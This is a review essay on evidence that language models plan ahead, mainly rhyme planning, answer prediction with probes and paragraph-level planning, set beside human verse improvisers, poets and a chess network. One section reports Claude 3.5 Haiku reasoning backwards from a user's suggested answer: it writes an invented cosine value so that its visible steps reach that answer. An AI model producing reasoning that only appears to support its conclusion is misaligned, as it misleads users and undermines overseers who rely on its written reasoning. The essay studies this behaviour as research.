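Both figures for Gemma-3-27B can be high because changing the last word also changes what the model copies to the line break.

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that do the copying. They ranked heads in the relevant layers by how strongly the line break attended to the last word. Patching the top three at the line break had almost no effect, but patching the top five together produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word and allowed only those five heads to carry the change to the line break. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the rate they got by replacing the whole hidden state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

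The evidence for a handoff in this model is fairly strong, even though it comes from few prompts. When Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering on a larger set of lines, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break works in Gemma-3-27B, and also in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

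However, Gemma-3-27B doesn't rely on the line break alone. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either one, but not when they blocked both.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) later looked for the same effect in four much smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the hidden states at the line break in every layer changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for small models. Jacopin also steered at the line break with features for particular rhyme words. In 703 of 720 samples, the word appeared as the first word of the new line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

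Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the Claude result, since the models are far smaller. The features were also selected differently. Anthropic's researchers traced theirs back from a rhyme the model had produced, while Jacopin chose features by the words they directly promote, which favours features that act on the next token. The experiment that replaced whole hidden states avoids this problem.

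Even a clear handoff doesn't show that a model has planned its line. Gemma-3-27B might store only the sound of "fear" at the line break and use it when the line is nearly over. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, and their prompts already included the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model couldn't choose a different opening to suit the new rhyme.

### Whether the second line leads up to its rhyme

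Maar and colleagues checked for backward planning with a regeneration test:

1. The model writes a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every".
3. The model supplies a new last word without knowing that the line has to rhyme with anything.
4. The researchers count how often the new word belongs to the original rhyme family.

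For comparison, they measured how often the new word belonged to one of the other nine families, and all the models chose the original family more often. Lines written under steering also led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and got a mostly negative result. For each first line, they took the model's original second line and the one it wrote under steering, and removed the last word of both. They then had the model complete each second line, keeping the first line in place and still steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered line led up to that rhyme, the model should have completed it with the rhyme more often than it did the original line, but the rates were about the same.

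Steering changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, it changed the line at an earlier point than ordinary random sampling did. But the new words apparently didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

Hanna and Ameisen also removed the steering and let the model finish both the original and the steered line again. It produced the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original line, but only about 60% of the time after the steered one. The model was bound to repeat its rhyme after the original line, because they had kept only couplets that rhymed and the model always chose its most likely token. The difference therefore may not mean that the original line leads up to the original rhyme.

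The regeneration test is a fairer test of backward planning because it measures whether the line by itself favours the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had the first line and the steering to guide it. A model that rhymes well might find a suitable word after almost any line, so their test could miss a modest contribution from the earlier words.

A model can also easily pass the regeneration test without planning far ahead. In another of Maar and colleagues' examples, the model ended its line with "the day and the night". Even with "night" deleted, "the day and the" makes it easy to guess. A model that looked back for its rhyme only a few words before the end of the line would therefore pass.

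A shared topic could also help a model pass. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about the moon, which then suggests "light". Steering partly rules this out, since the first line stays the same. But the average of many lines ending in "light", "night" and "bright" probably carries some of their meaning as well as their sound. The model may have written "Bathed in a golden", which leads to "light", because steering pushed it toward the topic of brightness rather than because it had planned the rhyme.

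Maar and colleagues also measured how early in the line steering began to change the model's predictions. Among couplets where the model rhymed reliably, an earlier change didn't necessarily produce better rhymes. Sometimes a suitable rhyme word came before the line would naturally have ended, much like an anticipation error in human speech.

### Planning a sound or a particular word

Most open models seem to prepare only a sound, whereas Claude had features for the word "rabbit" itself. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models between "light" and "night", which rhyme, so that the word changed but the rhyme sound did not. They could change the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

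Hanna and Ameisen found a few features for particular rhyme words that were active shortly before the word, such as one for "night" that was active before "in the night". They activated these features while models continued children's stories. In one story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". But even the best model used the chosen word, adapted the preceding words to fit it and made sense in only 10% of its continuations.

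An earlier study, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), gave the "grab it" prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues counted a feature as planning only if it directly promoted the later word, and if suppressing it early removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature they found in the model met all these conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only just before the model produced the word, so Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

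Nainani and colleagues' result concerns a single poem, and the definition of planning excludes a model that has planned only a sound. They found features for sounds such as "et", but these wouldn't count because they don't promote "habit" in particular. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues' claim about rhyme families in small models.

### Model size and instruction tuning

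In all three 2026 studies, larger models generally rhymed better or showed more signs of planning. The two are hard to separate because researchers can't find a rhyme plan in a model that can't rhyme. Maar and colleagues report that all their measures of planning rise with rhyming ability.

Size alone can't determine whether a model uses the line break. Ma and Rui found no such use in Llama-3.1-70B, while Maar and colleagues found it in the smaller Gemma-2-9B. Both models that use it are Gemma models, but Gemma-3-12B doesn't use it, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

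Training may also matter. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, the instruction-tuned models rhymed more often than the base models and scored higher on most measures of planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that tuned models were much better than base models at choosing "is" before a number, but slightly worse at choosing "an" before a noun.

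Nainani and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming tasks. They examined 60 tasks that the tuned model solved and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. A feature for the "1" that selects this element was active before the model wrote an earlier comma in the command. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

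The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it was preparing both a correct and an incorrect formula, and it wrote the correct one when the researchers suppressed the features for the other. They conclude that instruction tuning improves plans the base model already makes, rather than creating planning from scratch. However, the planning tasks may have been harder. Since the tuned model had solved every task by design, the base model could only do as well or worse.

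### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could combine Ma and Rui's word pairs with the regeneration test to find out how early in a line the rhyme affects the wording. They would need many pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". Each prompt would stop at the line break so that the model wrote the whole second line. They would then delete the first line and the last word of the second, and have the model finish the line. They would repeat this with the last two words deleted, then the last three, and so on.

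The two words in a pair mean nearly the same thing, so a difference in the endings would come mainly from the rhyme. Suppose lines written after "fright" lead to words like "night" more often than lines written after "fear". If the difference disappears once the last two or three words are removed, the model only prepares a short phrase. If it remains without the second half of the line, the model was already writing towards the rhyme in the first half.

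The same method could show whether steering at the last word alters a plan. The researchers would steer the model towards a new rhyme while it wrote the first half of the second line, then give it that half-line with the original first line and no steering. If steering only replaced the word to rhyme with, the model should return to the original rhyme as easily as it does after a half-line it wrote without steering. If steering changed a plan, the words already written should make the original rhyme harder to reach and the new one more likely.

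Such an experiment would need far more than five pairs of lines, because in Gemma-3-27B the success rate of patching at the line break ranged from 40% to 90% across Ma and Rui's pairs.

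## How human poets and improvisers plan rhymes

Someone finishing a couplet can choose the rhyme word first and write towards it, or start the line and hope to find a rhyme. The choice probably depends on the task. Someone improvising aloud has a few seconds to prepare and can't take back what they have sung, while a poet working on paper can reject a rhyme and rewrite the lines around it.

Most of the evidence about how poets plan rhymes comes from their own descriptions, because researchers can't remove a planned word from a poet's mind to see how the line changes.

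### Thinking up the end first in Basque verse singing

Bertsolaritza is the art of improvising and singing verses in Basque. At festivals and championships, a moderator often gives the singer, or bertsolari, a topic, and she starts to sing within seconds. She sings to an existing tune, which sets the number of syllables in each line. The rhymes in a verse usually share one ending, so she needs four or five words that rhyme, and occasionally as many as nine. Using a rhyme word twice in the same sense is the technical error that juries and audiences punish most.

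In *The art of bertsolaritza* (2001), Garzia, Sarasua and Egaña report that the basic strategy is to think up the end of the verse first. The singer then knows where she is heading and can finish on her strongest line, which the audience doesn't know she made up first. Sarasua and Egaña are bertsolaris themselves, and Egaña won the national championship in 1993 and 1997.

One example from Garzia and colleagues is a verse that Aitor Mendiluze sang at a festival in 1997. His topic was a good friend's offer of pills to improve his performance, which he was hesitating to accept. Mendiluze's first idea was that he would be better but no longer himself. He fitted this into a line of ten syllables and one of eight. At least three wordings would have worked, ending in "ordea", "utzita" and "gabe". By their account, he chose "ordea" for its impact and because he knew enough suitable words ending in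 "-ea".

After 15 or 20 seconds, he began a verse of 12 lines with seven rhymes:

| Rhyme word | What he sang | When he chose the word |
|---|---|---|
| noblea | He had thought his friend honest | While singing |
| gordea | But the friend has a hidden, dark side | While singing |
| dotorea | The offer is not as nice as it seems | While singing |
| umorea | The pills will improve his mood | While singing |
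| doblea | They will double his skills | While singing |
| hobea | He could be better than he is | Just before starting |
| ordea | But he would not be himself | First of all |

Mendiluze had his last two lines ready about 40 seconds before he sang them, while people describing a picture usually have only a noun or a phrase ready when they start. But Mendiluze had almost none of the words he would sing before those lines, so counting words ahead can't describe his planning scope.

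For the middle of the verse, he seems to have found each rhyme word first and then thought of something to say with it. "Gordea", meaning something kept hidden, suggested the friend's dark side. Garzia and colleagues remark that bertsolaris never say quite what they want, only what the metre and the available rhymes permit.

This evidence is self-report at best. Mendiluze did not co-write the book, so its account of his thoughts may come from what he told the authors or from how they work themselves. The book also gives advice to singers, and it may describe a tidier process than the one that takes place on stage.

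Garzia and colleagues describe exceptions. Sometimes a bertsolari can't think of an ending and has to start without one, or forgets it halfway through. They also say that planning the ending first doesn't work in two of the formats. In one traditional format, the moderator sings the beginning of the verse, which sets the topic and the rhyme, and the bertsolari has to continue immediately. In another, two or more singers build a verse together, taking turns after each rhyme. Bertsolaris apparently plan the end only when they have time, much as Ferreira and Swets' students did less of the sum in advance when they had to beat a beep.

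### Scanning bertsolaris

A bertsolari who has chosen an ending still has to find enough words that rhyme with it. Garzia and colleagues compare her mental store of rhymes to a daisy. In the daisy for "-ina", the most common and versatile words, such as "egina" ("done"), are at the centre. The petals hold smaller groups, such as adjectives, loanwords or words with related meanings. A singer who takes words from different petals is less likely to repeat a word, and her sentences will be more varied.

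The daisy interested researchers at the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language in San Sebastián. Euskal Kazeta's *Basque scientists want to know what makes bertsolaris tick* reported their plans in February 2012. According to Zientzia.eus' *Rhymes in the scanner*, they tested 18 bertsolaris, including Egaña. For comparison, they looked for a group of verse-singing students and a group of Basque speakers who don't improvise, both matching the bertsolaris in age, sex and use of Basque.

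In one test, the bertsolaris improvised on 30 topics inside a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow to show where the brain is more active. The researchers recorded brain activity separately while the singers heard each topic, prepared the verse and sang it.

Only first impressions are available, and it is unclear whether the team published its final results. When the researchers asked bertsolaris for words beginning with "k", many of the words they gave also rhymed. This suggests that they search for words by rhyme even when the task doesn't require it. Brain areas involved in vision were sometimes active while the bertsolaris prepared a verse. Kepa Paz-Alonso, who led the study, thought they might be picturing either the scene or the rhyming words.

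Neither observation shows that bertsolaris choose the ending first. In Zientzia.eus' *The bertsolari brain*, the centre's director says he has been told that they start at the end, so the researchers learned this from the singers rather than discovering it. The division into phases was also imperfect. Aitor Sarriegi, one of the bertsolaris scanned, thought it was too much to ask him to hear the topic without starting to think about it.

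### What the freestyle rap studies measured

Freestyle rappers improvise rhyming lyrics over a beat. NIH's *This is your brain on freestyle rap* (2012) describes a study in which Siyuan Liu and colleagues scanned the brains of 12 freestyle rappers with at least five years' experience. Each rapper performed twice to the same eight-bar track, once with improvised lyrics and once with rehearsed ones. During improvisation, activity rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, which the researchers associate with motivation, and in areas involved in language, emotion and movement. It fell in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which normally helps monitor and control behaviour.

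The experiment compares improvising with remembering, but the rappers who improvised had to think of something to say, find all the other words and fit them to the beat, as well as choose rhymes. Any of these other tasks could have caused the difference in activity.

Functional MRI is also too slow to show whether a rapper chooses the rhyme at the end of a line before he begins the line. Blood flow responds to brain activity over several seconds, and a rapper can finish a line in two or three.

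The lower dorsolateral activity doesn't establish that rappers don't plan ahead, because the area has several functions and we can't tell from the lower activity which of them the rappers were using less. Scientific American's *The Neuroscience Lessons of Freestyle Rap* links the area to working memory, which a bertsolari presumably needs to keep an ending in mind. Inferring a mental process from brain activity is known as reverse inference, and the British Psychological Society expected critics to object to it in the study itself. The result also may not apply to written poetry, since Scientific American says some slower, more deliberate creative work increases activity in the same area.

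*Psychoacoustic Similarity Judgments in Expert Rappers and Laypersons* (2023) compared how expert freestyle lyricists and other people judged half-rhymes between invented words, such as "freet" and "yeek", which share a vowel but not a final consonant. The experts accepted half-rhymes at a different rate, so they may have a different range of words to choose from when they improvise. But the participants didn't produce any rhymes themselves.

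A brief search of the literature found no experiment that has timed a person's choice of a rhyme word. Researchers could probably adapt the distractor method from picture naming by asking people to complete couplets aloud, using only first lines for which most people choose the same rhyme. If a distractor related in meaning to that rhyme made people start speaking later, they were probably already choosing the last word of the line.

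### A poem written over three and a half months

Written verse can leave a record of how the poet worked. Drafts show which words she replaced, and a log of her keystrokes would show whether she typed the end of a line before its beginning. She could also say her thoughts aloud while writing.

In *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025), Keith Holyoak, a cognitive psychologist and poet, relies on introspection and on notes he made just after finishing a poem. The 18-line poem, "The Sifter", began with a scene in the television series *The Leopard* in which a dying prince searches the ashes of his mistakes for some happiness. Holyoak's own house had recently burned down, and he had watched people sift through the ruins.

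He chose the title within minutes but then made little progress for three months, mostly playing with the first three lines. He had picked a six-line stanza rhymed abcbac, partly because he could write those three lines without deciding on any rhymes. In this respect he worked the opposite way from a bertsolari.

The first line ended in "rake", so the fifth had to end in a rhyme for it. Holyoak found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, which led him to "last year's first snowflake", an image of something beautiful that can't have survived. It never snows where he lives, and he says the image didn't come from experience. The rhyme came before the image, much as Mendiluze got the idea of the friend's hidden side from "gordea".

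The poem's other six-line stanza ends in "sifter", and its third line had to rhyme with that word. Holyoak considered "drifter" but thought it forced and too obvious, so he settled on the looser rhyme "laughter". Readers see "laughter" three lines before "sifter", but Holyoak chose it to match the later word.

He calls introspection psychology's "oldest and most disreputable method", and his account covers only one poem by one poet. He is unlikely to be wrong about finding "flake" in a dictionary, but he may not know all his reasons for preferring "laughter".

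The day after he finished, Holyoak gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for a poem of 18 lines. It began to output one after about 15 seconds and needed only a few more to complete it. The poem included this couplet:

> Mistakes, like ashes, drift away,
> Yet golden specks of joy will stay.

Holyoak explains this rhyme with the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku, as though GPT-5 had also prepared "stay" at the line break. But he didn't examine GPT-5's hidden states, and the disagreement over open models shows that it is risky to assume one model works like another. The couplet itself is also weak evidence of planning, because after mistakes that "drift away", a line beginning with "yet" and reaching "joy will" could easily end in "stay" even if the model had not planned it.

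Two poets who didn't know who wrote the poems both identified GPT-5's. One found it bland and the other called it a system of platitudes. Their criticisms are evidence about the poem's quality, not about how it was planned, since a writer can plan a rhyme carefully and still produce a dull line.

### Comparing people with Claude 3.5 Haiku

Mendiluze and Claude 3.5 Haiku both seem to have had a rhyme word before starting the line that ended with it. The evidence for Claude is stronger because researchers changed the planned word and the line changed with it, while the evidence for Mendiluze is only a description.

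Their tasks also differed. Mendiluze could choose his own rhyme sound and had 15 or 20 seconds to think, whereas Claude had to continue at once from a first line that fixed the sound. The closest equivalent to Claude's task in bertsolaritza is the format in which the moderator begins the verse. Garzia and colleagues say that singers in this format don't have time to plan the ending. The singers might still choose each rhyme a few words in advance, as some open models seem to do.

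It is less clear whether people hold several candidates at once, as Claude did with "rabbit" and "habit". Mendiluze had both "hobea" and "ordea" ready, but for different places in the verse. Holyoak considered "drifter" and "laughter" for the same place, though perhaps at different times. The daisy is held in long-term memory, and a singer who knows twenty words ending in "-ina" may have only one in mind. People may also consider and reject words too quickly to notice, and so be unable to report them.

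Holyoak could revise any line, and at one stage he replaced the poem's "I" with "you". A bertsolari, like a language model, can't take back what she has already produced, but she can change an ending she hasn't yet sung. She often has to do this when two singers argue in alternate verses, because her opponent may say something that makes her prepared answer irrelevant. One bertsolari complained that singing three verses against a particularly unpredictable opponent meant thinking up six.

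A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also draft and revise a poem. GPT-5 may have done so during the 15 seconds before its poem appeared, which would make its method more like Holyoak's than like improvisation. Even a model that writes no drafts has learned from many revised poems.

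## Predicting a whole response before it is written

Some researchers think that after a language model has processed a prompt, but before it outputs a token, its hidden states already contain information about the whole answer, such as its length, its conclusion or the animal that will appear in a story. Similarly, a bertsolari who has her last two lines ready before she starts to sing knows how the verse will end.

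Earlier work looked only a few tokens ahead. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues used a single hidden state from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to predict the model's output two or more tokens later. Their accuracy exceeded 48% at some layers. Many phrases are easy to complete once they have begun, so the model need not be planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and her colleagues didn't call it planning.

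### Six properties of an answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six properties of a coming answer:

| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Respond to a general request | Number of tokens | – |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps | – |
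| Character | Write a story with an animal in it | Which of four animals | 25% |
| Chosen option | Explain, then answer a multiple-choice question | Which of five options | 20% |
| Correctness | Answer a difficult multiple-choice question | Right or wrong | 50% |
| Factual stance | Discuss a statement, then say whether it agrees | Whether its view matches the facts | 50% |

The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models always output their most likely token, so each model had only one possible response to each prompt. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer, and the researchers reported results for the model layer and probe size that worked best.

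The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated closely with the real ones for the tuned models, and less closely for the base models. The probes beat chance on the other four properties in both kinds of model. When Dong and colleagues trained a probe on one collection of stories or maths problems and tested it on another, it was less accurate but still better than chance. In further tests on length and animals, larger models gave better results than smaller ones from the same family.

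The researchers enlarged their data with answers cut off several tokens before the animal's name or the chosen option. If the test examples included some of these, the scores may be partly due to words the model had already written.

Hanna and Ameisen later repeated the animal task using only the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, which both studies tested, their probe had an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. F1 combines the share of each animal's cases that the probe predicts correctly with the share of its predictions of that animal that are correct. Random guessing would give at most about 0.25. Scores for Qwen-3 models ranged from below 0.5 to about 0.6. A probe can therefore often predict which animal will appear before the model has written anything.

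Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the answers. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers suggest that a model begins with an overview, then works more locally, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. But the cut-off answers in the training data may have trained the probes more on the beginning and end than on the middle, which could produce the same dip.

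In a separate test, the models had to estimate the length of their answer or name the animal in advance. The base models performed at or below chance, and the tuned models did only slightly better. Dong and colleagues conclude that models encode more about their answers than they can report. The comparison slightly favors the probes, which were trained on many answers of known length, while the models had at most a few examples.

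### What the prompt gives away

A person could predict several of these properties from the prompt alone. A request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a definition, and a model is more likely to get a hard medical question wrong than an easy one. If a story begins beside a pond, the new animal may well be a duck or a frog.

As with "financial records" and "accountant", the hidden states could encode "pond", and the probe itself could infer "duck" from it. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with chance, but not with a classifier given only the prompt text, so we can't tell how much the hidden states add. It would also be useful to train the same probe on a different model's hidden states for the same prompts. If it predicted the first model's answers equally well, it would probably be relying on the prompt.

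Dong and colleagues did consider a narrower problem, which they call a first-token shortcut. Suppose a model can answer a yes-or-no question in either English or French. A probe that detects the language of the first word can predict whether the answer will contain "yes" or "oui", but this is hardly planning. To avoid such shortcuts, they asked models to explain before choosing an option, and excluded stories that named an animal in the first two words. These precautions prevent a probe from predicting the outcome from the first word alone, but it may still be able to do so from the prompt.

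They also argue that because the information builds up over the layers, it must come from learned computation and not from simple correlations in the input. However, accuracy should rise after the first layer even if the probe is only detecting the topic, because attention first has to bring information about the prompt to the last token.

### Replacing the end of the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen used activation patching on the animal task to test whether models use the information the probes detect. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked it to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They then paired each prompt with another that had produced a different animal, and replaced the first prompt's last-token hidden states at every layer with those from the second.

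If those hidden states determined the animal, the model should have switched to the one from the second prompt. In every model, this happened in fewer than 10% of cases. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. Patching worked somewhat better in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen-3 models.

This is good evidence that the last token doesn't hold a firm choice of animal. It doesn't rule out a choice stored elsewhere, because the model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt. Hanna and Ameisen accept that a plan spread over several features would require patching all of them. The model may instead have picked an animal that suited the story only when it came to name one.

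They think planning is unlikely here for another reason. One story began with Mia and her father polishing their car, and the model continued, "As they worked, a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals can be small and curious, so the words before "fox" do little to prepare for it. Their second condition, backward planning, is therefore probably not met, though "fox" could still have been within the model's planning scope.

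The experiment covers only one of the six tasks. In the others, a model might well commit itself earlier, especially if it has to defend a choice. Dong and colleagues left such causal tests to future research. Their discussion of first-token shortcuts came before Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, so it was not a response to it.

### Reading the next paragraph at a paragraph break

In a long answer, a model might prepare what comes next at natural stopping points, such as paragraph breaks. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, found that the hidden states at a paragraph break carry significant information about the following paragraph. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to decode that information into text, mainly with Llama-3.2-3B.

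In their first method, they give the model a prompt containing only a paragraph break, replace the hidden states there with those from the original text, and let the model write. In the second, a trained linear map converts the hidden states into an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a text), and a separate decoder turns the embedding into a paragraph.

They compared each result with the paragraph the model had originally written:

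| Source of the new paragraph | Similarity in meaning (1 = identical) | Related subject or closer | Shares some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplanted hidden states | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Model given the whole preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

A blank prompt alone gave a similarity of 0.20, and adding the first five tokens of the real paragraph raised it to 0.50. The hidden states were therefore about as informative as those five tokens. They mostly indicated the next paragraph's subject and little else about its content.

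The blank prompt is a weak baseline for the same reason that chance is one in Dong's study. A paragraph about the Maya often follows another paragraph about the Maya, so the linear map could do well by detecting the topic of the text so far. A better comparison would give a model only the previous paragraph.

Pochinkov and colleagues partly avoid this problem in an experiment where Gemma-2-9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture. They transplanted hidden states from tokens around the break between the paragraphs and measured how similar the resulting text was to the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity was 0.12 for states taken before the break, 0.48 for those taken at the break and 0.65 for those taken after it.

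The model therefore seems to prepare the new topic only on reaching it, which Pochinkov and colleagues call "just-in-time" planning. However, it didn't have to invent the topic. In a similar experiment, the prompt included instructions to write about cleaning a house and then about either kidney disease or monster trucks. With such instructions, a model can look up the second topic when it finishes the first paragraph.

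An advantage of transplanting is that the model itself has to use the information, without a trained probe to infer anything. Hidden states from another prompt seldom changed the animal in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, but there the model still had the original story to use, while a blank prompt gives it nothing else. Hidden states at one position can thus be enough to suggest a topic even if the model doesn't normally rely on them.

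Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to read an outline of the whole answer from the hidden states just after the prompt. The outline they recovered had at least a related subject in 54% of cases, but shared at least basic details with the actual text in only 24%. The prompts already gave the title, rough topics and approximate length of each text, so even the match in subject is weak evidence of a plan. They conclude that this fairly small model either doesn't plan a whole outline or represents it in a way that a linear map can't recover.

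### Reasoning backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues provide better evidence that a conclusion can shape the words leading up to it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, multiply it by 5 and round the result. They also told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4 when multiplied by 5.

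In the attribution graph, "0.8" depended on the user's suggested answer, 4, and on the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had apparently worked out which cosine would produce that answer. The true cosine is about 0.76, so a reader could easily mistake 0.8 for a rough calculation. When the user did not suggest an answer to a problem of this kind, the researchers found no sign that the model calculated the cosine.

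This case meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The representation of 4 leads the model to output 4 several tokens later, which is forward planning. The representation does this by making the model first write 0.8 as a step toward 4, which is backward planning.

The user supplied the conclusion, though, so the example doesn't show that the model chooses its own conclusions in advance, or that it had worked out 0.8 by the end of the prompt. It may have looked back at the 4 only when it had to give a cosine, much as some open models look back for a rhyme near the end of a line. Once it had written 0.8, it could reach 4 by ordinary multiplication, without any stored plan. The result is mainly a warning to anyone who monitors a model's written reasoning, because the steps may depend on the answer they appear to support.

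Hanna and Ameisen did not look for this behaviour in Qwen-3, because the models they studied struggle with such complex tasks. A researcher could test for it in a more capable open model with Dong's multiple-choice task, in which the model explains before it answers. The researcher would intervene at the end of the prompt to steer the model towards another option, then check whether the explanation starts to favour that option before naming it. If it did, the model would be arguing towards a conclusion not stated in the prompt.

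### How people prepare a turn in conversation

People in conversation often start preparing an answer before the other person has finished. *Timing in Conversation* describes a quiz by Bögels, Magyari and Levinson with questions such as "Which character, also called 007, appeared in the famous movies?" Another version of the question put "007" at the end. When the clue came early, people answered sooner after the question ended, so they had probably started planning while still listening.

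*The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Barthel, Sauppe and colleagues, 2016) studied this in a more natural exchange. German speakers listened to someone list the objects she had, then named the remaining objects on their own screens. Some of her sentences ended with the last object, as in "I have a door and a bicycle", and others ended with an extra verb, "besorgt" ("gotten"), which the listeners did not need for their reply. The listeners started planning as soon as they had heard enough to know what to say, even if the verb was still to come. *Next Speakers Plan Their Turn Early and Speak after Turn-Final "Go-Signals"* (Barthel, Meyer and Levinson, 2017) concludes that people then wait for signs that the turn is ending before they speak.

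Because these replies were short, the experiments tell us more about when people start planning than about how much of a long turn they plan. *What do we know about the mechanisms of response planning in dialog?* argues that preparing a reply while listening is difficult and often unnecessary. In recorded conversations, speakers often continue something they said earlier instead of responding directly to what they just heard. The chapter suggests they had probably planned only part of what they wanted to say before they began.

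Brown-Schmidt and Konopka ask whether fluent speakers need to have a complete message before they start talking. They tracked people's eye movements as they described objects in their own words, and found that speakers could add new information to the message while talking. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus (2006) explain that this is useful in conversation because speakers notice new things and get feedback from their listeners as they talk.

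Levelt distinguishes two kinds of planning that help describe a longer turn. In macroplanning, a speaker decides which points to make and in what order. In microplanning, she turns each point into a message she can put into words. Someone explaining why she is moving house may know from the start that she will end with the rent, before she has a message ready for any of the sentences in between. The chosen option and the number of reasoning steps in Dong's study would belong to macroplanning, and a paragraph's topic is perhaps one point in such a plan.

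### Whether anything in a model plays the part of a message

Like a speaker's message, the hidden states at a paragraph break carry some of the content of a text before the model has chosen most of its words, and the model can turn that content into new sentences. But the content recovered so far is mostly a topic, such as Mayan architecture, while a speaker's message also includes who does what to whom.

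Researchers could test whether the hidden states at the break before a paragraph contain its roles as well as its topic. One prompt would ask for a paragraph in which a dog chases a cat, and the other for one in which a cat chases a dog, so the two paragraphs would have the same subject and nearly the same words. If the model wrote the right version after the hidden states were transplanted into a blank prompt, those states would contain the roles. The test would work best if both paragraphs opened with the same neutral sentence, since the hidden states at the break also determine the first word, and starting with "dog" or "cat" could reveal the roles.

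A model may often manage without a message of its own because the prompt already specifies much of what to say. When a user asks for a paragraph about house cleaning and then one about monster trucks, the model can attend to the instructions at every token. A speaker has to decide on her point herself and keep it in mind while she talks. Prompts that leave the content open, such as a request for a story on any topic, would therefore be better for finding a message in a model than most of the prompts in these experiments.

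## Looking ahead in chess by a neural network and by human experts

A researcher looking for a plan in a language model usually has to guess what the plan might be, because many stories could begin the same way. In chess, every future move has a name, such as "rook to h4", and a strong program can check whether it is the best one. Some positions have only one winning move, which wins only because of what the player can do next. If a neural network finds the winning move, the researcher knows which later move to look for in its hidden states.

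### The Leela network and how it learned

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without the search. The network takes a single position and gives a probability for each legal move, all in one pass through its 15 layers, so it can't try out moves or write down intermediate steps. On the chess site Lichess, a similar network playing without search reached a rating above 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

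The network is a transformer with roughly 100 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so a researcher can examine the hidden state at h4 as she would examine the hidden state at the word "is" in a sentence. Every square can attend to every other square. To score a move, the network uses only the final hidden states at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

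Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela's developers train its networks. The program plays games against itself, choosing each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through move a, P(a) is the probability the network gives to that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The factor c determines how much weight the search gives to moves it has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the search uses this estimate to update Q for every move that led there. The search therefore begins with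 moves to which the network gives a high probability, but turns to others if those lead to positions with low evaluations.

The developers then train the network to predict what share of the search's visits went to each move available in the position where the search began. The network Jenner and colleagues studied was trained on searches by an earlier model. A second output, computed from the same 15 layers, learns to predict the result of the game.

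### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the person solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves.
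- Leela gave at least 50% to each of them.
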